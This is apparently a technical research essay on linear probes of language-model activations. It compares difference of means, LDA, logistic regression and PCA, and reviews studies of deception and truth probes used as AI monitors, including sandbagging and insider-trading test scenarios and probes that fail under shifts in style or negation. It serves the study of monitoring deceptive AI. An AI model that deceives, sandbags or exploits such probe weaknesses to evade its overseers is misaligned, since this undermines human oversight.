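The third use of PCA keeps the top $k$ components and fits another estimator inside them. If the columns of $V_k$ are those components, each activation becomes the shorter list $V_k^\top x$. A classifier fitted to these lists has a direction $u$ with $k$ numbers, and $w = V_k u$ translates it back, so the result is still a linear probe on the original activations. For LDA it is

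$$w = V_k\,(V_k^\top \Sigma V_k)^{-1}\,V_k^\top \delta.$$

Yoo and Skapars's probes on 100 directions were logistic regressions fitted to PCA components. Calling such a probe "PCA" would be misleading, because the regression uses the labels to find the direction, while PCA only restricts which directions are possible.

Truncation and a ridge both make $\Sigma$ invertible, but a ridge keeps the low-variance components in the probe and stops LDA from amplifying them, whereas truncation deletes them. In the example, keeping only the top component fixes the direction up to its sign, so difference of means, LDA and logistic regression all get that component's AUROC of 0.71. The deleted component, $(0.62, -0.79)$, has only 13% of the variance, but it would reach an AUROC of 0.94 by itself because it lies within about 10 degrees of the LDA direction.

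## What classical theory predicts when examples are few

The formulas for the four directions use the true difference of class means $\delta$ and the true within-class covariance $\Sigma$. Researchers have to estimate both from the training activations, and the estimates get worse as the number of coordinates $d$ grows relative to the number of examples $n$. When Ronald Fisher introduced LDA in *The Use of Multiple Measurements in Taxonomic Problems* (1936), he had four measurements per flower and 50 flowers of each species. A probe trained on 400 texts from a model whose activations have 5,120 coordinates has about 13 coordinates per example.

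If $\delta$ and $\Sigma$ are known exactly and both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no classifier has a lower error rate than LDA. For two equally common classes, its error rate is $\Phi(-\Delta/2)$, where $\Delta = \sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$ is the sensitivity index $d'$ of the exact LDA direction. An estimated direction has a higher error rate, by an amount that depends on the estimator.

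### Many examples per coordinate

Efron (1975) compared LDA with unpenalized logistic regression on Gaussian classes that share a covariance. Both methods approach the same optimal direction in this setting, so they differ only in how fast they converge. Efron found that LDA's excess error, meaning its error above the minimum, is typically between one half and two thirds that of logistic regression. This ratio is the relative efficiency of logistic regression. When it is one half, logistic regression needs twice as many examples as LDA to do equally well.

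Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, set out the formulas behind this result. For two equally common classes, they reduce to

$$\text{excess error of LDA} \approx \frac{d}{n}\cdot\frac{\varphi(\Delta/2)\,(1+\Delta^2/4)}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{relative efficiency} = (4+\Delta^2)\,h,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $h$ is again the average of $p(1-p)$ over the examples.

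| $\Delta$ | Lowest possible error | Best possible AUROC | Relative efficiency of logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.76 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.998 | 0.34 |

Logistic regression is less efficient than LDA when the classes are far apart, because examples far from the boundary have almost no remaining error and so contribute almost nothing to $w$. LDA uses the position of every example to estimate the means and the covariance, which helps only if the Gaussian model is roughly right. Lee and Wang find that a linear support vector machine is even less efficient than logistic regression, at two fifths to two thirds the efficiency of LDA when the lowest possible error is between 4% and 10%.

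These results assume that $n$ grows while $d$ stays fixed, so probes with more coordinates than examples need a different theory. For example, with $\Delta = 3$, $d = 5{,}120$ and $n = 400$, the formula gives LDA an excess error of 180 percentage points, which is impossible.

### Why LDA breaks down when coordinates outnumber examples

The usual estimate of $\Sigma$, written $\hat\Sigma$, is computed from the deviations of activations from their class mean. The deviations within a class sum to zero, so 400 examples in two classes give at most 398 linearly independent deviations. In 5,120 dimensions, $\hat\Sigma$ therefore has zero variance along at least 4,722 independent directions, so it has no inverse.

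LDA's weights become inaccurate even before any estimated variance reaches zero. Suppose that the true variance is 1 in every direction and that there are twice as many examples as coordinates. By chance alone, the variances along the principal components of $\hat\Sigma$ then range from about 0.09 to 2.9. LDA divides by these variances, so it weights some directions about 34 times as heavily as others, although the correct weights are all equal. As $n$ falls towards $d$, the smallest estimated variances approach zero and the largest weights grow without bound.

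When $n$ is below $d$, software commonly uses one of two workarounds. A pseudo-inverse inverts the nonzero variances and gives every zero-variance direction a weight of zero, so $w$ lies entirely within the span of the training deviations. A tiny ridge $\lambda$ gives the zero-variance directions a weight of $1/\lambda$, which is so much larger than the other weights that $w$ ends up entirely outside that span. The two directions are perpendicular, yet a paper could report either as "LDA". Minimum-norm linear regression on the labels, which *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) equates with the "pseudo-Fisher" discriminant, gives the same direction as the tiny ridge.

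A difference of means needs no inverse, but it has sampling error too. Each class mean averages $n/2$ activations, so the noise in the estimate of $\delta$ has covariance $4\Sigma/n$. That noise widens the scatter of the scores:

$$d' \approx \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta + \tfrac{4}{n}\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}.$$

If every direction has variance 1, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ equals $d$ and the noise term is $4d/n$. LDA has the same noise in its means, and errors in $\hat\Sigma$ reduce its $d'$ further. Random matrix theory gives the size of this reduction. It is a factor of $\sqrt{1-d/n}$ when $n$ exceeds $d$. When $n$ is smaller, the factor is $\sqrt{(n/d)(1-n/d)}$ for the pseudo-inverse and $\sqrt{1-n/d}$ for a vanishing ridge. With 2,048 coordinates and $\Delta = 3$, the approximate AUROCs on new data from the same source are:

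| Training examples | Difference of means | LDA, pseudo-inverse | LDA, vanishing ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 2,100 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4,096 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 20,480 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Going from 1,000 to 2,100 examples makes LDA much worse. Raudys and Duin analysed this error peak in 1998. In their account, as summarised in *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning* (2016), each extra example improves the estimated means but also adds a dimension to the subspace in which the pseudo-inverse works. Near $n = d$, badly estimated small variances increase the error more than the better means reduce it. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) connects the peak to double descent, in which a model's error falls, rises until the model can just fit its training data perfectly, and then falls again. In the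 early experiments it reviews, a linear support vector machine showed no peak.

The table makes the difference of means look better than it is, because it assumes activations vary equally in all directions. In that case, $\delta$ is already the optimal direction, so LDA cannot improve on it even when $\Sigma$ is known.

### Ignoring the correlations

Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, compared pseudo-inverse LDA with the "independence rule", which divides each coordinate of $\delta$ by that coordinate's variance and ignores all correlations. This rule is diagonal LDA, and a difference of means on standardized activations approximates it. It gives the same direction as a difference of means on raw activations only if every coordinate has the same variance.

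They assume Gaussian classes with a shared covariance whose eigenvalues stay between two positive constants, and a $\Delta$ of at least some fixed size. The class means must also become negligible in the later coordinates at a known rate, so that suitably shrunken estimates of them are accurate even in very high dimensions. Their theorem then has two parts:

- As $d/n$ goes to infinity, the worst-case error of pseudo-inverse LDA tends to one half, which is random guessing.
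- If $(\log d)/n$ goes to zero and the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix stay bounded, the worst-case error of the independence rule stays below one half.

Bickel and Levina need only the case in which activations vary equally in all directions to prove the LDA result. The training deviations then span a random subspace, which on average contains about $n/d$ of the squared length of $\delta$. For 400 examples in 5,120 dimensions, this share is 8%, so $d'$ can be at most about 28% of $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is 3, perfect knowledge would allow an AUROC of 0.98, but the best direction within the subspace would be expected to reach at most about 0.72.

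Because the independence rule ignores correlations, it generally separates the classes less well than LDA even when the distribution is known exactly. If $K$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, the independence rule's $d'$ is at least $2\sqrt{K}/(1+K)$ times that of LDA. In the two-coordinate example of truth and formality, $K$ is 17 and the bound is 0.458. The independence rule's $d'$ there was 1.33 and LDA's was 2.91, which matches the bound, so the example is as bad for the independence rule as its correlations allow. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) shows that the two rules perform equally well only when $\delta$, measured in standardized coordinates, is an eigenvector of the correlation matrix. In one of the paper's illustrations, the error rate is 30.9% for the independence rule and 6.7% for LDA.

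Bickel and Levina also point out that their condition fails when every pair of coordinates has the same positive correlation. $K$ then grows in proportion to $d$, and the independence rule can fall to chance accuracy as well. A correlation of only 0.1 in 5,120 dimensions makes $K$ about 570 and the guaranteed ratio 0.08. A nuisance feature that moves many coordinates at once, such as the topic or length of a text, would produce such correlations. I therefore read the theorem much more as a warning against unregularized LDA than as a recommendation of the difference of means.

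Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared the same rule, also called naive Bayes, with unpenalized logistic regression. With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate, because it converges on the best linear classifier. But it can need a number of examples proportional to $d$ to approach its unlimited-data accuracy, whereas naive Bayes may need only a number proportional to $\log d$ to approach its own. Going from 2,048 to 5,120 coordinates multiplies $d$ by 2.5 and $\log d$ by only 1.12.

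The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates each coordinate separately. The chance that one estimated mean is badly off falls exponentially with $n$, so a modest increase in $n$ keeps thousands of these estimates accurate at once. The small errors still add up across coordinates, so Ng and Jordan also need the class difference to add up. It is enough that a fixed fraction of the coordinates differ between the classes by at least a fixed amount, and that the coordinates do not vary together too strongly.

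Activations may well fail this condition. If a $\Delta$ of 3 is spread evenly over 5,120 uncorrelated coordinates, the classes differ by 0.04 standard deviations in each, but an estimate of each difference from 400 examples has a standard error of 0.1. In that case the difference of means also needs examples in proportion to $d$, as the noise term $4d/n$ implies.

Ng and Jordan tested the idea on 15 small datasets, including medical records and congressional votes, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits of each. Naive Bayes was often ahead when examples were few, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as examples were added, which supported their theory. That theory covers logistic regression without a penalty. Since a heavy L2 penalty turns logistic regression into a difference of means, a well-chosen penalty should remove much of its disadvantage on small samples.

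### Repairing the covariance estimate

Jerome Friedman's *Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (1989) offers a range of classifiers between the extremes. One setting mixes each class's covariance with the pooled covariance, and a second mixes the result with a multiple of the identity matrix. The method chooses both settings by cross-validation on the training data. Only the second setting matters for a linear probe, and it moves $w$ along the path from LDA to the difference of means.

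Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf (2004) derived a formula for the amount of shrinkage that needs no cross-validation. It estimates the $\alpha$ that minimizes the expected squared error of the covariance matrix:

$$\alpha = \frac{E\,\|\hat\Sigma - \Sigma\|^2}{E\,\|\hat\Sigma - vI\|^2},$$

where $v$ is the average variance. The numerator measures sampling error, and the denominator measures how far the estimate is from a multiple of the identity. If the true variances are all equal, sampling error accounts for the whole distance, $\alpha$ is 1, and LDA becomes the difference of means.

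The result is very different when a few directions have much larger variances. If 20 of the 2,048 dimensions have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1, then with 400 examples $\alpha$ is about 0.18, equivalent to a ridge of about 0.42. Shrunken LDA then gives the 20 high-variance directions roughly 1/240 of the weight it gives to directions in which the training data do not vary.

Now let $\delta$ have a squared length of 16, with a quarter of it in the 20 high-variance directions. The formula for the difference of means gives an AUROC of 0.59. Deleting those 20 directions first would raise it to 0.93. Shrunken LDA should get most of this benefit, because 400 examples are plenty to find 20 directions with variances that large. Which estimator is better therefore depends on how unequal the variances are and whether $\delta$ overlaps with the high-variance directions, as well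 as on the ratio of coordinates to examples.

Regularization can also remove the error peak. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) cites earlier work in which optimally regularized regression has no peak. It also cites evidence that the peak occurs where $n$ matches a model's effective dimension, which can be well below the number of coordinates. Neither shrinkage method guarantees the best ranking of new examples, though. Ledoit and Wolf's formula sets $\alpha$ to estimate the covariance matrix accurately, and a different $\alpha$ may give a higher AUROC.

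### Random labels that a probe can fit

Thomas Cover counted in 1965 how many ways of labelling $n$ points a linear classifier can fit without error. If the points are in general position (in a plane, no three on a line) and the classifier has an intercept, the number is

$$C(n, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

For four points in a plane, this gives $2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14$ of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair.

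When $n$ is at most $d + 1$, the sum covers all $2^n$ labellings, so a probe in 5,120 dimensions can perfectly fit any of the $2^{400}$ (about $2.6 \times 10^{120}$) labellings of 400 examples. The share of labellings it can fit falls to one half only at $n = 2(d+1)$, which is 10,242 examples.

Perfect training accuracy is thus no evidence that a probe has learned a real pattern, since shuffled labels would produce it too. Many directions separate the training data, so the one that unpenalized logistic regression returns depends on the optimizer, the stopping rule or a penalty that the software applies by default. The direction with the widest margin may still rank new examples well.

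When a probe is trained on every token, the effective number of examples is closer to the number of replies than the token count suggests. For example, 400 replies of 50 tokens give 20,000 activations, but all the tokens in a reply share one label and have related activations, while Cover's count treats each label as free to vary.

### A test on language-model activations

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compares three of the estimators in this regime. The data cover 17 concepts, such as sentiment, urgency and deception, with 250 pairs of model-written passages for each. One passage in a pair expresses the concept, and the other is meant to lack it. Henry tested every concept on six models, which gives 102 combinations of model and concept. The models have 1 to 3 billion parameters, and their activations have 2,048 to 2,560 numbers. Henry trained each probe on 400 passages and tested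 it on the other 100. The estimators used the same layer and the same split, and both passages of a pair went to the same side of the split so that a probe couldn't score well by recognizing a near-copy of a training passage.

| | Difference of means | LDA | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean test AUROC | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Mean gain over difference of means, 54 easy combinations | – | +0.002 | +0.002 |
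| Mean gain over difference of means, 22 hard combinations | – | +0.117 | +0.119 |

Combinations count as "easy" if the difference of means reached 0.99 and "hard" if it stayed below 0.95. The median gain was only 0.008, so most of the average difference comes from a minority of cases. The gain on hard cases is probably somewhat inflated, because Henry sorted the combinations by the difference of means' test score. With 100 test passages, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03, so some combinations will have counted as hard partly through bad luck.

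Even so, this order reverses the one in the table for equal variances, where the difference of means does better with 400 examples in 2,048 dimensions. Real activations evidently have a covariance that LDA and logistic regression can use even with five or six coordinates per example. Henry doesn't state the shrinkage or the penalty, so the result doesn't show how much regularization this takes. Both methods can separate the training data perfectly here, which may be why their scores are so close.

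Another of Henry's measurements suggests that sampling noise is not the main problem for the difference of means. When Henry split each concept's pairs in half and computed the direction on each half, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 in seven models. Theory predicts a similarity of $1/(1 + c/m)$ for $m$ pairs in each half, where $c$ is the total variance of the pair differences divided by $\|\delta\|^2$. Henry fit this curve and got a median $c$ of 3.3 for GPT-2, which implies a similarity of 0.97 at $m = 125$.

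Google's Gemma-2-2b is an exception, with a similarity of 0.76 and a $c$ of about 49. Its pair differences are spread over many more directions, so it would need roughly 15 times as many pairs for an equally stable estimate. A trained probe could still detect the concepts in this model, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.999 on held-out pairs. Computing the direction on two halves of the data takes little compute and shows in advance whether there are enough examples for a difference of means.

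Henry also compared the difference of means with the top principal component of the uncentred pair differences. The difference of means was better by 0.007 at one layer and 0.005 at another. The gap was 0.003 where the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, and 0.139 where the similarity was below 0.90. The gap did not shrink as the number of training pairs rose from 10 to 200. Sampling error would have shrunk, so the principal component seems to be skewed by other variation between the passages, however many pairs there are.

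Deception was the only concept on which logistic regression also fell clearly short of a perfect score, reaching 0.976 while the difference of means reached 0.880. Henry suspects the labels are at fault, because even a probe with more weights than training examples could not fully separate the test passages. The model only read these passages about deceptive conduct, so the scores are not evidence about how well probes detect a model's own lies.

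### Test data from a different source

Efron, Ng and Jordan, and Bickel and Levina all assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, and Henry's test passages do too. On a new dataset with class difference $\delta_B$ and within-class covariance $\Sigma_B$, a probe's sensitivity index is

$$d'_B = \frac{w \cdot \delta_B}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_B\, w}}.$$

More training examples bring $w$ closer to the direction its estimator would find with unlimited data from the training source, but don't change $\delta_B$ or $\Sigma_B$. If that direction is a poor match for the new dataset, $d'_B$ stays low or even negative, however many examples the researcher adds. Cross-validation doesn't help either, because it chooses the shrinkage or penalty that works best on the training source.

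Classical theory therefore predicts estimation error but gives little indication of how well a probe transfers. LDA transfers poorly in a comparison across 18 datasets of true and false statements and on models trained to answer wrongly when given a cue. A high score on held-out data from the training distribution would not have revealed this.

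## How accidental features mislead each estimator

Accidental features of the text can change both the class difference $\delta_B$ and the within-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ of a new dataset. A change in a nuisance feature, such as formality, alters $\Sigma_B$. A spurious feature can alter $\delta_B$ because it correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. For example, length is a spurious feature if the deceptive replies in the training set happen to be longer than the honest ones.

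### A nuisance feature that changes

In the two-coordinate example, LDA's direction, $(9, -8)$, cancels most of the formality by subtracting one coordinate from the other. Now suppose that the new texts are all equally formal but differ in emotional tone, which raises the first coordinate and lowers the second. If tone has variance 2, as formality did, $\delta_B$ is still $(2, 0)$ but the covariance becomes

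$$\Sigma_B = \begin{pmatrix} 2.25 & -2 \\ -2 & 2.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

LDA's subtraction now amplifies the effect of tone. One unit of tone moves the score $9x_1 - 8x_2$ by 17, almost as much as the gap of 18 between the mean scores of true and false statements. The within-class variance is $2.25 \times 145 + 2 \times 2 \times 72 = 614.25$, so $d' = 18/24.8 = 0.73$ and the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.70. The difference of means uses only the first coordinate, whose variance is still 2.25, so its AUROC stays at 0.83.

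The top component of the pooled training data rises from 0.71 to 0.98, but only because it pointed roughly along the formality direction, $(1, 1)$, which happens to be perpendicular to the tone direction, $(1, -1)$.

A different change reverses the order of LDA and the difference of means. Suppose that the new texts vary in formality, as before, but with a variance of 8 instead of 2:

| Estimator | Training source | Tone instead of formality | Formality with variance 8 |
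|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Ridge LDA, $\lambda = 4$ | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| LDA | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Top component of pooled data | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

LDA gives little weight to formality, so more variation in formality does it little harm, but it can make the difference of means less accurate. The difference of means can also do worse when the nuisance direction changes. If tone moved only the first coordinate, with the same total variance, both the difference of means and LDA would fall to 0.75.

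The ridge LDA row also shows how a moderately penalized logistic regression would perform, since the two give the same directions for Gaussian classes. Cross-validation on the training source would choose a very light penalty here, because in-distribution AUROC is highest at the LDA end of the penalty range. That choice is right only if the nuisance features keep the same directions outside the training source.

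### A spurious feature that reverses

For the other kind of shift, suppose the first coordinate measures truth and the second measures statement length. True statements are longer than false ones in the training data, so $\delta = (2, 2)$, but shorter in the new data, so $\delta_B = (2, -2)$. The two coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, and their variances, $s_1$ and $s_2$, are the same in both datasets.

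The difference of means weights both coordinates equally. On the new data its gap is $2 \times 2 - 2 \times 2 = 0$, so its AUROC is 0.50 whatever the variances are. LDA divides each weight by that coordinate's variance. If $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1, 9)$, its direction is $(9, 1)$, the gap is $18 - 2 = 16$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{90} = 9.49$, so the AUROC is 0.88. If $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(9, 1)$, the direction is $(1, 9)$, the gap is $-16$ and the AUROC is 0.12.

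| Estimator | Training source, either covariance | New data, truth varies less within a class | New data, length varies less within a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ridge LDA, $\lambda = 4$ | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| LDA | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Top component of pooled data | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Each estimator has the same training score in both cases, so testing on held-out data from the training source can't show whether a probe will work or rank statements backwards.

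With uncorrelated coordinates, the gap on the new data is proportional to $\delta_1^2 - \delta_2^2$ for the difference of means and to $\delta_1^2/s_1 - \delta_2^2/s_2$ for LDA. The difference of means therefore inverts when the spurious feature moves activations further than truth does, and LDA inverts when the spurious feature separates the training classes better than truth does. The top component favours coordinates that vary a lot, whereas LDA gives them less weight. Penalized logistic regression again falls between LDA and the difference of means.

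The worst case is a reversal of the correlation between length and truth. If length were merely uncorrelated with truth, so that $\delta_B = (2, 0)$, all of these probes would stay above 0.5, though LDA would score only 0.56 when length varies less within a class.

Staged training data are quite likely to mislead LDA. If every deceptive example follows one template and every honest example another, a feature that reflects the template can be almost constant within each class, and LDA or lightly penalized logistic regression will then give it a large weight. The difference of means weights the feature only by how much its average differs between the classes.

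### Affirmative and negated statements

Negation produces this kind of reversal in practice. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) investigated why probes trained on statements such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany" can fail on statements such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace in several models, including Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B. One direction in this subspace separates them whatever the wording, while the other depends on the statement's polarity (whether it is affirmative or negated).

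Write $\tau$ for truth ($+1$ or $-1$) and $p$ for polarity ($+1$ for affirmative, $-1$ for negated). The finding then amounts to

$$x = \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P + \text{other variation},$$

where $t_G$ is the general truth direction and $t_P$ the polarity-sensitive one. In affirmative statements $p$ is always 1, so truth moves activations along $t_G + t_P$. In negated statements it moves them along $t_G - t_P$. A difference of means fitted on affirmative statements has a gap on negated ones proportional to $\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2$ if the two directions are at right angles, and the ranking inverts if $t_P$ is the longer of the two.

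*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports such a case in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. A direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction $t_G$, which averages the affirmative and negated truth directions, reached 0.954 on the negated ones. The affirmative and negated directions had a cosine similarity of $-0.415$, so if they are equally long, $t_P$ is about 1.56 times as long as $t_G$.

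If the training set contains only affirmative statements, $t_G$ and $t_P$ always occur together and no estimator can tell them apart. Once it contains some negated statements, the choice of estimator starts to matter. Suppose that a share $q$ of both the true and the false statements is affirmative. The difference of means is then $2t_G + 2(2q-1)\,t_P$, so the polarity-sensitive part cancels completely only when $q$ is one half. LDA has more to work with, because polarity now varies within each class and adds a variance of $4q(1-q)\,\|t_P\|^2$ along $t_P$. LDA reduces the weight on $t_P$ accordingly. With $t_P$ 1.56 times as long as $t_G$, and other variation of $\|t_G\|^2$ in every direction, the AUROCs on negated statements would be:

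| Share of affirmative statements in training | Difference of means | LDA |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

These figures assume unlimited data and a much simpler covariance than real activations have. Still, they show how varied training data can help LDA and logistic regression more than the difference of means. The difference of means needs the variation to be balanced, while LDA only needs enough variation to estimate the covariance.

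Principal components do badly here even with balanced data. Vicidomini took pairs of true and false statements of both polarities, subtracted the activations within each pair, and computed the top component of the differences without centring them. It had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 with the general one. This follows from the formula, because affirmative pairs differ by $2(t_G + t_P)$ and negated pairs by $2(t_G - t_P)$, so the differences vary most along whichever of $t_G$ and $t_P$ is longer. A probe along $t_P$ ranks affirmative statements correctly and negated ones backwards. Averaging the same differences, each taken as true minus false, would give the direction of $t_G$.

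Mixing subject matter also lowered the top component's score. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, all affirmative, Vicidomini's component scored 0.938 and a logistic regression scored 0.989. On a mixture of two larger datasets, CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the component scored 0.638 and the regression 0.841. Both comparisons are in-distribution, so they show that the top component misses available information, but they don't show how either probe would transfer.

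Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector around the general direction. It classified 93.8% of cases correctly in 52 realistic scenarios where the model itself might lie. They deliberately trained it on both affirmative and negated statements, so the result depends at least as much on the training data as on how they computed the direction.

### Writing style

Two studies from 2026 change the style of the text, and one compares estimators directly. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) used 500 medical exam questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote them in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, the shorthand of clinical notes, and internet slang. Mishra and colleagues asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer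 was correct and took the activation at the last token of the question. They trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on all four versions of the other 100.

The logistic regression had a mean AUROC of 0.775 on textbook prose.

| Model | Drop in other registers, logistic regression | Drop in other registers, difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.064 | 0.045 |
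| Gemma-3-4B | 0.085 | 0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.126 | 0.073 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Mean | 0.095 | 0.075 |

The difference of means lost less in every model, but Qwen accounts for about two thirds of the average advantage. On clinical notes, the hardest register, the difference of means scored higher in all four models, by 0.070 on average. If the two estimators did equally well on textbook prose, this gain accounts for the whole average advantage, since $0.070/3$ is about 0.02. With only 100 test questions, the differences of less than 0.01 on Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B mean little. But the comparison uses the same layer for both estimators, and Mishra and colleagues chose it by the logistic regression's scores, which should, if anything, favour that method.

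Logistic regression probably did worse than the difference of means on clinical notes because its L2 penalty was too light. The 400 questions give 800 training examples, fewer than the number of coordinates in any of the four models, so a lightly penalized probe can separate them perfectly and depends heavily on the examples nearest the boundary. Mishra and colleagues think the penalty made logistic regression rely too much on the textbook distribution, but a heavier penalty moves it towards the difference of means, so penalizing the weights can't be what made it worse. Refitting with a range of heavier penalties would test whether the penalty was too light.

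Changing the training data had an effect of similar size. When Mishra and colleagues kept the total at 400 training questions but divided them equally among the four registers, the logistic regression gained 0.061 on average in the three registers other than textbook. On clinical notes it gained 0.122 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.127 in Llama-3-8B, and it lost at most 0.03 on textbook prose. Variety may not explain the gain, because a probe trained on patient language alone averaged 0.728 over all four registers, almost the same as the 0.729 for a probe trained on the mixture.

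The logistic regression's AUROC fell by 0.21 on a different set of exam questions, MedMCQA, a larger drop than the change in register caused. Rewriting 100 of those questions in the style of the training exam barely changed the AUROC (0.559, against 0.561 before), so question format didn't cause the drop. Mishra and colleagues suspect the way the exam's wrong answers were written, but they inferred this only by ruling out other causes. They also found that in some of its most confident errors, the probe rejected correct answers containing an explicit "not" or similar word.

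Style had a much larger effect in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), which used Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions under an instruction to be honest or to give false answers. Kumar trained L2-penalized logistic regressions on the activation at the last token of the reply. On unstyled replies, these probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.998 in all four models.

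Kumar then tested the probes in eight styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English, formal academic prose and sarcasm. The mean AUROC fell to 0.759 in the 4B model and 0.485 in the 27B model. The 27B mean is close to chance, but the probe may rank examples well in some styles and backwards in others.

Adding four of the styles to the training data almost removed the problem. On the other four, which the probe had not seen, the mean AUROC was 0.979 in the 4B model and 0.983 in the 27B model. The estimator did not change, so the training data account for the whole improvement, which was about 0.5 in the larger model. By the arithmetic above, a style that varies within each class is no longer a reliable sign of the label, and logistic regression can learn to cancel it. A difference of means should benefit less, unless the styles are balanced between the classes, but Kumar did not test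 one.

Kumar also trained classifiers on only the top $k$ principal components. The AUROCs on unstyled replies were:

| Components kept | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

A linear classifier on 50 components still uses a single direction, and here that direction is nearly perfect. The first row therefore doesn't establish the conclusion in Kumar's abstract that deception does not lie along a single direction. The low scores for $k = 1$ show that the direction of greatest variance is a poor deception probe, because other properties of the replies vary more. Kumar's tests across types of deception are better evidence against a single universal direction, since transfer stayed poor even after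 the probe was refitted at the layer that suited the new dataset.

The model's uncertainty about its next word is one accidental feature that Kumar did rule out. Lying might make a model less certain, and a probe could detect that instead of the lie. Removing the part of the probe's score that uncertainty predicts lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

### Keeping only the components that transfer

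If a probe errs because it gives weight to accidental features, one remedy is to delete them before fitting it. Yoo and Skapars tried this on their role-play probe, which had done worst on sandbagging and better on the two versions of the insider-trading scenario. In the easier version, the model has to confirm that it did not use inside information. In the harder one, it writes a report on its trade.

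They standardized the activations, computed the top 100 principal components of the role-play data, and searched for a small set that transferred well:

1. Start with no components.
2. Try adding each remaining component in turn. Fit a logistic regression to the role-play examples using only the chosen components and the new one, and measure its AUROC on labelled examples from the test domain.
3. Keep the component that raises the AUROC most.
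4. Stop when no component raises it by more than 0.001.

The search kept 15 components on average for the insider-trading report, 8 for the confirmation and 14 for sandbagging. On the report, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929, within about 0.02 of the AUROC of a probe trained directly on that dataset. On sandbagging, it rose from 0.606 to 0.832, compared with 0.869 or more for direct training. In every case, the role-play data alone determined the weights on the chosen components.

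These results are a rough upper bound on what a real monitor could expect, because the search used labels from the test domain to choose the components. The bound is not strict, since a search that adds one component at a time may miss a better combination. Yoo and Skapars split each test set into five parts, chose the components on four and measured the AUROC on the fifth, so the search did not simply memorize the test examples. But the labels still gave it a great deal of information about the new domain, because they guided a choice among about $4 \times 10^{16}$ possible sets of 14 components out of 100. An operator who has never seen an example of the new deception can't use this procedure.

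Yoo and Skapars then tried simpler rules for finding the right components. Keeping those with the greatest variance matched the search only on the confirmation task, where the original probe already did well, and fell far behind on the two harder datasets. When given the whole dataset, the search chose 13 components for the report, and only three of them are among the 20 with the greatest variance. Standard truncation to the first few components would therefore have deleted most of the 13.

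Ranking components by their weight in the role-play probe did no better than using the full activations, so the components that probe weighted most heavily were evidently not the ones that transferred. Ranking them by their weight in a probe trained on the test domain worked well on the report, less well on the confirmation, and fell below chance on sandbagging. A component can separate the classes in the test domain and still hurt performance if training on the role-play data gives it the wrong sign or too much weight.

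One method recovered part of the gain without using labels from the test domain. For each component, Yoo and Skapars gave the language model GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest scores and the eight with the lowest. They had it describe the contrast between the two groups and rate from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They ran the rating twice and kept the 19 components that received a 6, the highest rating given, both times.

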